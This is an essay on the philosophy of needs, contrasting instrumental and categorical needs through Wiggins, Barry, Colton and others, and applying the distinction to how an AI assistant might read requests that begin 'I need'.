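# Categorical and instrumental needs, and how an AI assistant should read "I need"

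## What "I need" can mean in a request

Philosophers who study needs commonly sort them into two kinds. An instrumental need is a need for something as a means to a goal the person happens to have, as a traveller needs a visa to enter a country. A categorical need is a need for something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whatever their goals, such as food or water. David Wiggins, Garrett Thomson and Harry Frankfurt developed this distinction in the 1980s, and later writers have revised and disputed it.

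The difference also bears on a newer question, which is how an AI assistant should read the requests it receives. An assistant in this sense is an AI system that answers people's requests in conversation or carries out tasks for them. Most run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce text of its own. People often put their requests to an assistant in the form "I need", and what follows those two words varies widely:

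- "I need a synonym for 'important'."
- "I need a cover letter by five o'clock."
- "I need to know if I can take ibuprofen with my blood thinner."
- "I need somewhere to sleep tonight."
- "I need a drink", said by someone who depends on alcohol.
- "I need a match", said by an arsonist.

### Asking, reporting and giving a reason

A speaker can use "I need" to ask the hearer for something, to report that something is necessary, and to claim that the hearer has a reason to provide it. Someone who types "I need somewhere to sleep tonight" is probably asking for help finding a bed, reporting that she can't go without one, and offering that fact as a reason to help her.

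Other cases involve only part of this. The person who wants a synonym is asking for one, but "necessary" is too strong a word for it. Her essay would be fine with "important" left in, and "significant" or "major" would probably work equally well. An assistant still has reason to help her, because she asked and the answer takes little effort. If the drinker says "I need a drink" to a friend who has nothing in the house, or types it to an assistant that can't pour him one, he may only be reporting how he feels, without asking for anything.

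The arsonist who says he needs a match is making a request, and his report is true, since without a match or something like it he will have no fire. But he has no claim on the hearer, because whether an instrumental need gives others a reason to help depends on its end, and arson is a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* uses this example to limit an idea that attracts moral philosophers, that facts about needs can establish what people ought to do. If John has a migraine, for instance, it seems a plain matter of fact that he needs a painkiller, and this seems to give anyone who has some a reason to offer him one. The arsonist's case shows that this inference doesn't hold for instrumental needs in general.

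Even a categorical need gives other people a reason to act only while it is unmet. Everyone needs sleep, but nobody has a reason to offer a bed to someone who has just woken from a good night's rest. Philosophers call the standing need "dispositional" and the present, unmet one "occurrent". The word "tonight" in the fourth request suggests an occurrent need. People can also have a reason to help when nobody has asked. For example, a passer-by ought to help a person lying unconscious in the street if they can do so with little effort or risk.

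### "I need" as a form of request

Linguists call an utterance designed to get someone to do something a "directive". Susan Ervin-Tripp's *Is Sybil there?* (1976) examines the forms that directives take in American English. *Directives* (Craven and Potter, 2010) summarizes her classification, which has six types, each illustrated by a request for a match. A speaker can make a need statement ("I need a match", which is also the arsonist's sentence), use an imperative ("Gimme a match"), embed the imperative in a question ("Could you gimme a match?"), ask permission ("May I have a match?"), ask a question that leaves the desired act unstated ("Gotta match?") or drop a hint ("The matches are all gone").

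"I need a match" is literally a report about the speaker, but Ervin-Tripp argued that hearers mostly don't infer a directive from its literal meaning. Some hints do require inference, as do some questions that leave out what the speaker wants. In other cases, people who share a knowledge of their obligations understand a directive promptly and may never consider its literal meaning. Bellinger and Gleason (1982), in *Sex Differences in Parental Directives to Young Children*, similarly treat forms such as "Can you…?" and "You need to…" as routines that are close to idioms. They contrast these with a father's remark to his son that the wheel of a toy car was going to fall off, from which the boy had to infer that his father wanted him to tighten it. "I need a match" seems closer to the idioms, since the speaker names the thing wanted and leaves out only who should supply it, which is usually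 clear from the situation.

If that is right, the literal meaning of "need" may not matter in many requests. Someone who types "I need a synonym" may not be trying to assert a necessity, just as someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" isn't trying to find out about the hearer's abilities.

The wording still affects how a request comes across. "Could you write me a cover letter?" can be answered with a yes or a no, but "I need a cover letter by five o'clock" is grammatically a statement, so a flat "no" would sound like a denial that the speaker needs one. Craven and Potter compare requests along two dimensions from earlier work by Traci Curl and Paul Drew, entitlement and contingency. Entitlement is how far speakers present themselves as having a right to what they ask for. Contingency is how far they allow for the hearer being unable or unwilling to provide it. Someone who says "I wonder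 if you could" claims little entitlement and allows for much contingency. Someone who simply states a need makes no allowance for the hearer's ability or willingness, which may be why the request can sound pressing even when the matter is small.

Ervin-Tripp found that the form speakers choose for a request varies with the rank of the two people, how well they know each other, how difficult the task is and whether the hearer would normally have a duty to do it. According to Bellinger and Gleason's summary of her findings, speakers generally use imperatives with people of lower rank or familiar equals, and indirect forms such as "Can you…?" with superiors, unfamiliar equals and anyone for whom complying would mean some sacrifice.

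The closest look at "I need" itself is in Childs's *Directing and requesting*. Childs searched television documentaries about families and recordings of 28 family mealtimes, and found fifteen candidate requests built on the phrase. In the examples Childs prints, sons are speaking to their parents, and each has just heard a request or an instruction. A mother tells Wayne, aged ten, that he isn't going anywhere and might as well eat his food. After a couple of false starts he says "I need a drink", and she tells him to get some water. Another mother asks Kevin, aged eighteen, whether he is getting his hair cut that day. He says "I need money", and then that the haircut will cost fifty dollars.

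Both needs are instrumental, and both serve an end the parent has just set. Wayne will stay at the table if he can have a drink, and Kevin will have the haircut if someone pays for it. A parent who refused would be obstructing their own instruction. Childs concludes that the force of these requests depends on where they come in the conversation, and that the meaning of "need" and the thing requested can't explain it alone. By contrast, parents in the same recordings used "I want" to direct their children ("I want you back by six"), usually about something the child would do later and out of sight, and no child used it to direct a parent.

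Fifteen requests from a handful of families are too few to show how English speakers in general use the phrase, and an older study gives some reason to expect large differences between communities. *Directive use in a migrant agricultural community* (Weigel and Weigel, 1985) tested Ervin-Tripp's predictions about imperatives, embedded imperatives and need statements among migrant farmworkers on the eastern seaboard of the United States, most of them Black men. Contrary to most of the predictions, the workers used imperatives almost exclusively. Weigel and Weigel attributed this largely to antagonistic relationships within the community. A listener who suspected a serious need only on hearing "I need" would have misjudged these workers, who could presumably be hungry or ill without ever using those words.

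### Instrumental and categorical needs

The form of the request therefore reveals little about the need behind it, if there is one. A rough way to find out is to ask "What for?" The woman who needs a cover letter will say that she is applying for a job. If she decides she doesn't want the job, she no longer needs the letter, and nothing bad has happened to her. The same question sounds obtuse when put to a person with nowhere to sleep. They could answer that they don't want to spend the night in the cold, but that is already obvious, and changing their plans wouldn't remove the need.

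The ibuprofen question is harder to classify. If the person asking decides not to take ibuprofen, she can do without the answer, much as the job applicant could do without the letter. But if she is about to take it, or took some an hour ago, the answer may determine whether she is seriously harmed, because ibuprofen taken with a blood thinner can cause dangerous bleeding. The drinker's need is even harder to classify. Unlike the job applicant, he can't get rid of his need by deciding to stop drinking. Alcohol also damages him, but stopping suddenly can make a heavily dependent person dangerously ill.

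The two kinds of need go by several names. Wiggins uses "categorical" for needs that he defines in terms of harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomson calls the two kinds "derivative" and "basic". Other names for the categorical kind are "absolute", "fundamental" and "non-contingent". These labels have different overtones. "Basic" suggests a short list of things that everybody needs, such as food and water, but few people need insulin, and those who do can't do without it. "Absolute" may suggest a need that outweighs everything else, which a categorical need doesn't have to do. Some philosophers, including Brian Barry, deny that needs have any weight apart from the ends they serve. Philosophers also disagree about whether the word "need" has one meaning or two.

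### Needing and wanting

Needing something is different from wanting it, and on the usual view either can occur without the other. A person can want another scoop of ice cream without needing it, and can need exercise without wanting any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of young children, who often don't want the food they need because they don't see why it matters. Among the six requests, the synonym is something the writer wants but could easily do without. Needing without wanting is harder to find in a list of requests, since people seldom ask for what they don't want. It is more likely to show up when a message leaves out something the person needs. For example, someone on a blood thinner who asks only how many ibuprofen tablets to take for a headache needs a warning that she hasn't thought to ask for.

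The contrast matters morally because a want usually gives other people only a weak reason to satisfy it, while a serious need seems to give them a strong one. Sceptics reply that what counts as a need keeps changing. People once merely wanted refrigerators, central heating and internet access, and many now count them as needs, so perhaps a need is just a desire that society has come to expect people to satisfy. Changes in how people live can explain some of this while preserving the contrast, because they can make people depend on things they once only wanted. Where a government takes benefit claims only online, for example, a person without internet access may go hungry, which is a real harm even if it only recently became possible.

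Hunter, in *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, rejects the usual view and argues that to want something is to lack something one needs. The idea draws on an older use of "want", as in "the wheel wants greasing". On this account, a thing's needs depend on what it takes to be a good thing of its kind, so a thirsty geranium wants water because it lacks water and can't be healthy without it. Wanting ice cream fits too, because everybody needs a little joy at times and ice cream is one way to get it.

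Hunter also has an answer to cases like the arsonist's. Suppose Susan decides to become an assassin. A good assassin needs a compact and powerful weapon, but Susan ought not to be an assassin, so Hunter suggests that she may not really need the weapon. By the same reasoning, the arsonist's "I need a match" might be false. On the more usual account, it is true but gives nobody a reason to help him. Either way, the hearer would not give him a match. The theory makes little practical difference to the other requests, because Hunter accepts that wants range from slight to dire, and a hearer would still have to tell them apart.

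Hunter notes that people may say they "merely want" ice cream to avoid exaggerating how much it matters. This implies that speakers choose between "want" and "need" partly for effect, which applies to requests whichever theory is right. Glass (2015), in *Strong Necessity Modals*, argues that "you need to" ties an obligation to the hearer's own priorities or interests, while "you have to" may only report an outside rule. Glass studied only the second person. If the point carries over to the first person, "I need to know if I can take ibuprofen" presents the answer as serving the speaker's own interests, which can be anything from idle curiosity to survival.

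### The same words, said to an assistant

An assistant that treats "I need" as only a polite imperative will handle the synonym and the cover letter well, but it may also send a list of mid-priced hotels to someone who has no money and nowhere to go, or tell the arsonist what to light a fire with. Treating every "I need" as a claim of serious need would be tiresome, since a user who wanted another word for "important" would first have to read about emergency services.

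Family members rarely face this difficulty. Wayne's mother had just spoken to her ten-year-old and could see the plate of food in front of him, so she knew he meant water or something like it. When a dependent drinker opens a conversation with the same four words, the assistant may have no earlier exchange to go on and no idea who is typing. "Get a drink of water" was a good answer to Wayne, but it could be a dangerous one for a man who stopped drinking yesterday and has begun to shake.

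## Instrumental needs and where their weight comes from

When the job applicant says she needs a cover letter, she leaves out the obvious part, that she needs it to get an interview. The full form of a claim about an instrumental need is "A needs X in order to Y", where X is a means and Y is A's end. The need gets whatever importance it has from Y. It is harder to say how much of Y's importance X gets, because that depends on how A would fare without X.

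### With the means and without it

An instrumental need stops when the person no longer has the goal it serves, as the applicant's would if she stopped wanting the job. McLeod (2015), in *Two Philosophies of Needs*, distinguishes the need from the fact it depends on. He can't write without a comfortable place to do it. That is true even when he is busy with something else, but he needs such a place only when he is trying to write.

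Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, gives a more exact definition. He prefers the term "goal need", because the things people need in order to avoid harm are usually means as well, so "instrumental" wouldn't set the two kinds apart. A person has a goal need for X if they have some goal Y, other than X itself, and two things are true:

- if they had X, they would reach Y;
- if they didn't have X, they would not reach Y.

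A traveller with a passport and a plane ticket needs a visa in this sense, because she will get into the country with one and won't without one. The essay writer who asks for a synonym fails the second condition if her goal is only to finish the essay, because she could finish it without one. Colton uses "goal" loosely, for any end a person has adopted, even one they do nothing about, such as having taller trees than the neighbours. But a mere desire is not enough: he would love to be able to hold his breath under water for five minutes, but he hasn't made this a goal, so he doesn't need to start training.

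The first condition implies that someone can need two things together without needing each of them. Suppose a man who is mending a chair needs a hammer and a nail. Colton denies that he therefore needs a nail, because a nail won't get the chair mended if he can't get a hammer. Colton supports this with another case. The passengers on a falling plane, who will be badly injured when it lands, need to put on parachutes and jump. If needing both things meant needing each of them, they would need to jump even if there were no parachutes on board, and jumping would kill them.

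A person can be right about their goal and still wrong about what they need. An applicant who asks for a cover letter the day after the deadline doesn't need one unless someone can persuade the employer to accept it late.

Both conditions are too strict for most cover letters, because even an excellent letter may not win an interview. Colton therefore gives a second version in terms of chances. In his example, he needs to be at the bakery at seven tomorrow to buy fresh baguettes before they sell out. Being there doesn't guarantee him any bread, but it is very likely that, at seven, he will have a better chance of getting some if he is there than if he isn't. By this standard, the applicant needs her letter if it would improve her chances at all, and the essay writer needs a better word if it would make a good mark even slightly more likely. On this version, you learn very little from the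 fact that someone needs X until you also know how much X would help.

### Barry's argument that the end carries the weight

In 1965 Brian Barry argued that needs give people no reasons of their own. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whenever someone says that they need X, it makes sense to ask what they need it for.
2. The answer is some end Y, and the need exists only because of Y.
3. The fact that X would help to bring about Y gives people a reason to provide X only if they have a reason to bring about Y.
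4. Therefore the need adds nothing to whatever reason there is to bring about Y.

Barry conceded that when people talk about human needs, the context often limits the ends to a few, such as health. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that need is "still derivative" and that "the only interesting questions arise in connection with the ends".

Philosophers disagree about whether the first two steps are true of every need claim. They are true of instrumental needs by definition, so for those needs the argument depends on step 3. McLeod points out that step 3 is a separate commitment, because a philosopher could hold that all needs depend on ends and still think that some needs give people reasons by themselves. But Barry and several others who take all needs to be instrumental, including Plant and Liss, think the value of meeting a need depends on the value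 of the end.

The example of the arsonist's match supports step 3. People should give a match to a camper who needs one to light a stove on a freezing night but not to an arsonist, and only the difference in their purposes could explain why.

Barry's argument gives this result only when combined with some view about which ends give people reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. He ought to press it if reasons depend on desires, but presumably not if they depend on what is independently valuable, even though pressing it fits his aims. A desire-based theory might likewise imply that the arsonist has a reason to look for a match, but it wouldn't follow that anybody else has a reason to give him one.

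The arsonist's need may also have negative weight, rather than none. *Ends to Means* (Bedke, 2017) suggests that some outcomes are "anti-ends", which people have reason to avoid, and that whatever would help bring them about gets negative weight from them. If a house fire is an anti-end, people have a positive reason to keep the match from him.

### Substitutes

A need that serves only one end has, roughly, at most the weight of that end, and most such needs weigh far less. Barry's view is easy to shorten to "a need is only as weighty as its end", but that gives only the upper limit.

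Even a necessary means may get less than the end's full weight. Kiesewetter, in *Instrumental Normativity*, defends the principle that if you ought to do something, you also ought to do whatever is necessary for it. The case of Professor Procrastinate, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Jackson and Pargetter, seems to count against it. He ought to review a book, and he can't review it unless he accepts the commission, but if he accepts, he probably won't ever write the review. He seems to have less reason to accept than the reliable Professor Dispatch does. Kiesewetter replies that objections to the principle all rest on actualism, roughly the view that what you ought to do now depends on what you would in fact do later. White (2016), in *Transmission Failures*, answers that Kiesewetter's defence relies on assumptions that don't hold without qualification. An editor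 deciding whether to send Procrastinate the book doesn't have to settle this dispute. She can't make him write, so she can treat his habits as lowering the chance of a review.

The other reason why weight goes missing is that people can often reach the same end in another way. Both effects fit into one formula:

weight of X = value of Y × (chance of Y with X − chance of Y without X)

Bedke considers this formula as an account of how much reason people have to take the means to their ends. He doesn't apply it to needs, but it suits them because Colton's second definition compares the same two chances.

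Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cover letter written for this job would give the applicant a 10% chance of an interview, and the old letter she would otherwise send would give her a 7% chance. If the interview is worth 100 points, the new letter is worth 100 × (0.10 − 0.07) = 3 points, because the old letter already provides most of the possible benefit. If she had no other letter, and this employer threw away applications without one, her chance without the new letter would be zero and the new letter would be worth 10 points. It would be worth the full 100 only if it were certain to get her the interview and nothing else could, which is what Colton's stricter definition requires.

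Brandon gives a more everyday example of a substitute in *The Philosophy of Need*. He said he needed a new bulb holder for a broken table lamp, but an electrician glued the crack in the old one, so a new holder would have made no difference.

The formula also gives a sensible answer about means that help cause something that would have happened anyway. Suppose a doctor is certain to give a patient a drug that will relieve her pain. A second drug would cancel the first drug's effect, then combine with it to form a third drug that would also relieve the pain. The second drug would be part of the cause of her relief, but she would have had the relief without it, so the formula gives it a weight of zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the doctor shouldn't give the second drug however little it cost, which suggests that there is no reason at all to give it.

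Bedke nevertheless rejects the formula, because he thinks it makes the value of a means depend too much on what else is available. In his example, he has a 75% chance of finishing a paper if he stays at home or goes to a coffee shop, and a 25% chance if he goes to the movies. If he didn't stay at home, he would go to the coffee shop, so staying at home makes no difference and gets no weight. If he didn't go to the coffee shop, he would go to the movies, so going to the coffee shop gets a good deal of weight. But the two places are equally good for writing, so they should get the same weight. Bedke would instead compare each option with the worst thing he could do for his paper, which puts home and the coffee shop both 50 percentage points above the movies.

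This objection is fair when someone is deciding which of their own options to take. It is weaker when someone else is deciding whether to supply what a person needs. The worst thing the applicant could do is not apply at all, but if she already has a good letter, the fact that she might not apply is no reason for anyone to write her another.

The difficulty returns when several people could help. Suppose each of two friends would write the letter if the other didn't. Then neither friend's help makes a difference, and if both reason this way, she may get no letter. The friends can avoid this by first asking how much she needs a letter from somebody, and only then which of them should write it.

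Stegenga (2012), in *Probabilizing the end*, prefers a ratio to a difference. He takes the proportion of people who used the means among those who reached the end, and divides it by the same proportion among those who didn't reach it. In his example, 80% of people who lose weight have been exercising, compared with 60% of people who don't. The ratio is about 1.3, so exercise is a minor means to losing weight.

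Suppose that 500 of 1,000 applicants write a new cover letter and the rest send an old one. With the chances given above, 50 of the first group get interviews and 35 of the second. About 59% of the people interviewed wrote a new letter, compared with about 49% of the people rejected, a ratio of 1.2. If every chance were a hundred times smaller, this ratio would hardly change, but the weight of the letter would fall from 3 percentage points to 0.03. The difference between the chances therefore seems a better guide than the ratio to how much somebody needs a thing.

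None of these measures takes account of the harm the means would do. Kiesewetter and Gertken (2020), in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, imagine a president who could get rid of a mild headache by taking a pill, or by launching a nuclear missile that would kill him and hundreds of thousands of other people. Some philosophers accept that the headache gives him a reason to launch the missile, though one that other considerations vastly outweigh. Kiesewetter and Gertken deny that it gives him any, because they think having an end gives a person a reason to take some means to it, but not a separate reason for every action that would work. The formula gives the same result as long as the president would otherwise take the pill. If he had no pills, the formula would give some weight to launching the missile, and he would have to set the deaths against it.

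### One means, several ends

An instrumental need can also weigh more than any one of its ends. The applicant needs her phone to take calls from employers, talk to her sister and get into her bank account. If each of these is worth 20 points to her and the phone raises her chance of each by 50 percentage points, her need for the phone gets 10 points from each, or 30 in total. Someone who asked what she needed the phone for and stopped at her first answer would miss two thirds of that weight.

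Simply adding up the value of the ends works only when the means can serve all of them together. Bedke notes that staying at home might make him more likely to finish his paper and more likely to grade his students' papers, although he doesn't have time for both. Having dinner and listening to music don't compete, but the ends that money serves usually do. Someone with fifty dollars can buy a haircut or a pair of shoes, but can't count the full value of both. Bedke adds that some ends may matter in such different ways that they can't be added on a common scale.

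Breathing is an extreme case, because people need it for almost everything else they do. Stegenga argues that the wish to get married gives a person hardly any extra reason to breathe, even though nobody can marry without breathing. That sounds right for someone whose breathing is in no danger, but wrong for someone who is choking and will lose the chance to marry along with everything else. The formula fits the choking person better, because it compares their prospects if they keep breathing with their prospects if they stop.

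### Chains of means

Most ends are themselves means to something further. Brandon traces his need for a bulb holder through several steps. He needed it to fix the lamp, and he needed to fix the lamp to have light in a certain place as cheaply as possible. He had to keep his expenses down so that his family could live as they were used to, which he wanted in order to keep them happy. At about this point, he says, people feel there is no room for another "what for?"

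Other chains end in serious harm. The applicant may need the letter to get an interview, the interview to get a job, the job to pay her rent and the rent money to keep her home. Colton counts rent money among the needs that have to do with how well a person's life goes, rather than with whatever goals they happen to have. A small favour at the start of such a chain could help to prevent a disaster at the end of it, but each uncertain or replaceable step reduces how much it helps. With more invented numbers, the chain might look like this:

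| Step | Chance with it | Chance without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New letter, for an interview | 10% | 7% | 3 points |
| Interview, for the job | 25% | 0% | 25 points |
| Job, for keeping her home | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

If each step affects later ones only through the next step, we can multiply the differences. The letter improves her chance of keeping her home by 0.03 × 0.25 × 0.30, or a little over one fifth of a percentage point. Much of the reduction comes from the first step, because her old letter is nearly as good. The last step reduces the effect less, but she might still keep her home without this job, perhaps by finding another or borrowing from her family.

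Most of a need's weight can come from a small contribution to something very important. Suppose keeping her home is worth 1,000 points and enjoying the job is worth 100. The letter gets 2.25 points from the home and 0.75 from the enjoyment, for a total of 3. For another applicant, whose savings would cover the rent without the job, the letter would get only the 0.75. Even if both applicants typed the same request, hers would weigh four times as much as his.

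All of this depends on each step leading to the next. If her landlord will evict her on Friday and the job wouldn't pay her until the end of the month, the letter can't help her keep her home. Someone who wants to help her stay there will have to find another way to cover the rent. The letter may still be worth writing to help her get the job.

It can also be a mistake to work out weights one step at a time without checking each step against the end the chain is meant to serve. In Kiesewetter and Gertken's example, you have a reason to make your friend happy, and buying him a present is a means to that. Stealing his money is a means to buying the present, and killing him is a means to stealing his money. If each step passed its weight on to the next, your reason to make him happy would give you a reason to kill him. They avoid this conclusion by holding that only final ends, those people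 have reason to pursue for their own sake, pass on reasons to means. Killing your friend is not a means to making him happy, so that end gives you no reason to do it.

The same mistake is possible with a cover letter. Claiming a degree the applicant doesn't have might raise her chance of an interview and could even get her the job. But if the employer later checked and dismissed her, she might be less able to pay her rent than if she had never applied. The letter more likely to get her an interview could easily be worse for the goal she wants the interview to serve.

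Something can be needed to prevent serious harm without being a categorical need. Losing her home would harm the applicant whatever her goals were, but without this particular letter she would usually have other ways to keep her home. The fewer other ways she has, the closer her need for the letter comes to her need for the home.

### Projects that people choose

This account may seem to leave too little room for ends that matter only because somebody has chosen them. A woman training for a marathon needs someone to look after her children on Sunday mornings. Giving up running would not harm her, and nobody had any reason to want her to run a marathon before she decided to. Even so, her friends now have some reason to help her.

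James Griffin gives the example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of a group of scholars who can have either an extension to their library or exercise equipment that would be good for their health. Health is the sort of thing people call a need, while the extension matters only because of the scholars' particular aims. But the scholars want the extension more, and Griffin thinks it would be odd to say that anyone was obliged to give them the equipment instead.

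Neither case refutes Barry. Step 3 requires that people have a reason to bring about the end, but it leaves open where that reason comes from, and part of it can come from the fact that someone has chosen the end. Choosing an end can't always be enough to give people a reason, because the arsonist has chosen his, but it may be enough when the end harms nobody. Such a reason lasts only as long as the choice does. If the runner loses interest in marathons, her friends no longer have that reason. This dependence on choice is typical of the needs that Frankfurt calls free and volitional.

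Griffin's case also proves less than it might seem to, because the scholars are choosing between two goods for themselves, and it is natural to let people decide how much of their own health to give up for their work. The case would be different if the library were built with money that would otherwise pay for a stranger's operation.

A need connected with someone's welfare does not always take priority over a mere want, either. Colton imagines a god who can turn one person's good year into a blissful one, but only by letting a stranger's migraine last five minutes longer. He thinks that perhaps the god ought to do it. How much is at stake on each side seems to matter, as well as the kind of need.

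How much the helper has to give up also matters. A friend might reasonably refuse to help the runner if it meant giving up her own Sunday mornings. An assistant can draft a cover letter in a few seconds, so it should help the applicant with savings as readily as the one who may lose her home, even though he needs the letter much less.

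## Categorical needs: Wiggins's definition and its repair

An instrumental need gets its weight from an end that somebody has. A woman with nowhere to sleep on a freezing night would come to harm whatever her ends were, so her need for shelter must have some other basis. Elizabeth Anscombe suggested in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) that to say an organism needs a certain environment is to say that it won't flourish without it. Joel Feinberg similarly suggested in *Social Philosophy* (1973) that people need whatever they would come to harm without.

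Anscombe anticipated the reply that it all depends on whether you want the organism to flourish. She answered that your wishes determine only whether its need influences what you do. A gardener who wants to get rid of a bramble can know that it needs water and still not water it.

In *Absolute Biological Needs*, McLeod (2014) uses this point to argue against the view that all needs are instrumental. Every plant and animal has biological needs, but many have no desires and therefore no ends. If all needs depended on ends, a wild plant's need for water would have to depend on some other creature's ends, and it plainly doesn't. Human beings also have biological needs before they can form plans.

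People have more needs under Anscombe's version than under Feinberg's, because a person can fall short of flourishing without being harmed. Most later writers have preferred to define needs in terms of harm, though they disagree about how serious the harm must be.

### Wiggins's definition

Wiggins developed the idea in "Claims of Need", an essay he first published in 1985 and included in his 1987 book *Needs, Values, Truth*. He thought the link between going without something and coming to harm had to be necessary. Suppose the only people in an office to escape the flu one winter are those who happened to have soup on the first Monday in December. Nobody needed the soup, because people could easily have stayed well without it.

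Boltvinik gives Wiggins's definition in the encyclopedia entry *Needs*. A person needs X absolutely, or categorically, if he will come to harm without it, whatever morally and socially acceptable course events might take in the relevant period. This standard is demanding. In one of Wiggins's examples, a man says he needs £200 to buy a suit. To claim more than an instrumental need, he would have to show that he can't get on without the suit, or that his life will be blighted without it.

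Wiggins also says needing something absolutely is equivalent to needing it instrumentally to avoid harm. McLeod objects that this makes a categorical need look like an instrumental need with a special goal. A newborn baby needs milk, for example, but is too young to have the goal of avoiding harm. The difficulty disappears if avoiding harm is just an outcome, which nobody has to aim for.

The more exact version of the definition is about possible futures. To apply it to the woman with nowhere to sleep, suppose it is now six in the evening:

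1. Start with the world as it is at six o'clock, with its actual history and laws of nature.
2. Consider every realistic and morally acceptable way in which things could go from there.
3. Set aside all the futures in which she has come to harm by tomorrow morning.
4. If at least one future is left, and she has shelter overnight in every one that is left, then she needs shelter.

Step 4 requires at least one unharmed future because otherwise people in hopeless situations would count as needing everything. If a man is going to die tonight whatever anyone does, there is no future in which he survives without a trombone, but he doesn't need one.

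The definition allows someone to have a need at one time for something she must have at another. At six o'clock the woman already needs shelter for midnight. A need for something in the future can also come and go as circumstances change. Colton gives the example of a friend's wedding next week. A year ago he didn't need to attend, because the couple seemed unlikely to marry. Now he does, but if they call the wedding off tomorrow, he won't need to any more.

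### The restrictions on the futures

The definition holds history and the laws of nature fixed, which ties it to the person's actual situation. The woman can't go back and book a room last week, and she can't get through the night by no longer feeling the cold.

Wiggins also leaves out futures that are not realistically conceivable, given the world's economic, technological and political state. According to Colton, this is because he was mostly interested in needs that could support workable political claims, and it makes little sense to claim something that nobody could provide. A man trapped in a cave with no way out may say he needs a miracle, but no realistic future contains one, so by Wiggins's definition he doesn't need it. Colton points out that one could relax the restriction to allow for this way of talking.

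The same restriction can also make something count as a need. Someone with type 1 diabetes counts as needing insulin partly because the definition excludes futures in which a scientist announces a cure tonight and delivers it to her by morning.

The futures must also be morally acceptable. Wiggins says that a man with no shoes needs money to buy them partly because stealing them is unacceptable. So some needs depend on moral judgements. If it is acceptable for a starving man to steal bread when he has no other way to get it, he needs bread but doesn't need the money to buy it. Someone who thinks theft is always wrong would say that he needs the money too, unless somebody is willing to give him the bread.

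Nothing in the definition depends on what the person believes. Boltvinik quotes Wiggins on this difference between needing and wanting. You can want something for a feature you only think it has, but you can need it for that feature only if it really has it. A woman on a blood thinner might want ibuprofen because she thinks it's a safe treatment for her headache. If she needs a safe painkiller, ibuprofen won't do, however sure she is that it's safe.

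### Needs and satisfiers

The woman may be safe tomorrow morning because she stayed at a hostel, a friend lent her a sofa or her sister picked her up. She has shelter in all three futures but a hostel bed in only one, so by Wiggins's definition she needs shelter but doesn't need the hostel bed. The bed is a satisfier, a particular thing that would meet her more general need.

This distinction helps answer sceptics who doubt that people have needs in common. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, all people need protection from hazards in their environment, but sensible precautions for Inuit differ from those for people who live among disease-carrying mosquitoes. Satisfiers also vary within a society. Everyone may need recreation, but some people get it from listening to music and others only from walking in the mountains.

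Economists usually treat satisfiers as goods and services. Boltvinik adds activities, relationships, information, capacities and institutions. Including information matters for an assistant, which can't provide a bed but can often find out which hostels have one free. For the woman who asks whether she can take ibuprofen, a correct answer may itself be what she needs.

One satisfier can also serve both a categorical need and a chosen goal. In McLeod's example, a house meets a person's need for shelter and gives him the chance to start the family he has long wanted. If he gave up that goal, he would still need shelter. McLeod also notes that categorical needs limit how much of a satisfier is good for someone. For example, people need to eat, but they also need not to overeat.

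### Gravity, urgency and vital needs

The definition separates needs from other things but doesn't rank them. Wiggins grades needs using several further terms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The gravity of a need, which he calls its "badness", is how bad the harm would be if the need went unmet. Its urgency is how soon someone has to act to prevent the harm.

Two requests that people might type to an assistant show that a need can be urgent without being grave, or grave without being urgent. At half past four, the applicant who needs a cover letter by five has an urgent need, but it isn't grave if she has an old letter that is nearly as good. The person asking about ibuprofen has a grave need, because the bleeding she risks could kill her. If she hasn't taken any yet, the need isn't urgent, because she can avoid the danger by holding off until she gets an answer tomorrow.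 If she took two tablets an hour ago, the need is just as grave but much more urgent. Wiggins introduced gravity and urgency as measures of categorical needs, but they apply just as well to an instrumental need like the applicant's.

A need is entrenched if it is hard to change or remove, and substitutable if something else would do instead. These are better treated as separate properties, although the encyclopedia presents them as opposites. The need for food is about as entrenched as a need can be, but almost any particular food has a substitute. Conversely, a patient may need a drug that has no substitute, but only until an operation ends her dependence on it.

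Wiggins calls a need basic if it results from a law of nature, an unalterable fact about the environment, or a fact about how human beings are made. The need for water is basic. Someone who can claim benefits only online may have a grave need for internet access, but that need isn't basic, because the government could accept paper forms instead. How entrenched the need is depends on the period considered, since the claimant can't get the rules changed by Friday but the government could change them by next year.

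Wiggins combines three of these measures to define a vital need as one that is grave, entrenched and scarcely substitutable. He thinks these are the needs that matter morally. The woman's need for shelter on a freezing night is vital, but her need for a bed in one particular hostel usually isn't, because another bed would do. The definition leaves out urgency, so someone with a month's supply of insulin in the fridge has the same vital need as someone who has just run out. That suits a government deciding what its citizens are entitled to, but a person or an assistant answering a request would also have to know how soon the harm would come.

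### Cases the definition gets wrong

Colton agrees that needing something is roughly requiring it to avoid harm, but he objects to how Wiggins defines "requiring". In one of his cases, you wake up at sunset stranded in a desert, wearing shorts and a T-shirt. It will soon be dangerously cold, and you have no supplies. You would naturally say that you need warm clothes, or a large campfire, or a dune buggy to drive to safety. But you could survive with any one of these, so none of them is in every future in which you survive. Wiggins's definition therefore implies that you don't need any of them, only something more general, such as "something that will keep you warm or take you to safety".

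A defender of Wiggins could reply that the clothes and the fire are satisfiers, and that the real need is the general one. This is reasonable as a theory of needs, but it doesn't fit the way people talk. If you said "I need a blanket" in that desert, nobody would think you were mistaken. Most requests name a satisfier, so a definition that made nearly all of them false would be of little use for interpreting them.

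In another of Colton's cases, a bomb will explode tomorrow unless you turn a key by noon today, but the key is too far away to reach in time. You still need to turn it, in the ordinary sense in which people can need what they can't get. For Wiggins's definition to give this result, futures in which you somehow turn the key must count as realistic, because otherwise there might be no realistic future in which you are unharmed. But if those futures are realistic, so are futures in which the bomb fails to go off. In these you are unharmed without turning the key, so the definition implies that you don't need to turn it. Someone who cares only about needs that a government could meet might accept this result, but it conflicts with the ordinary sense of "need".

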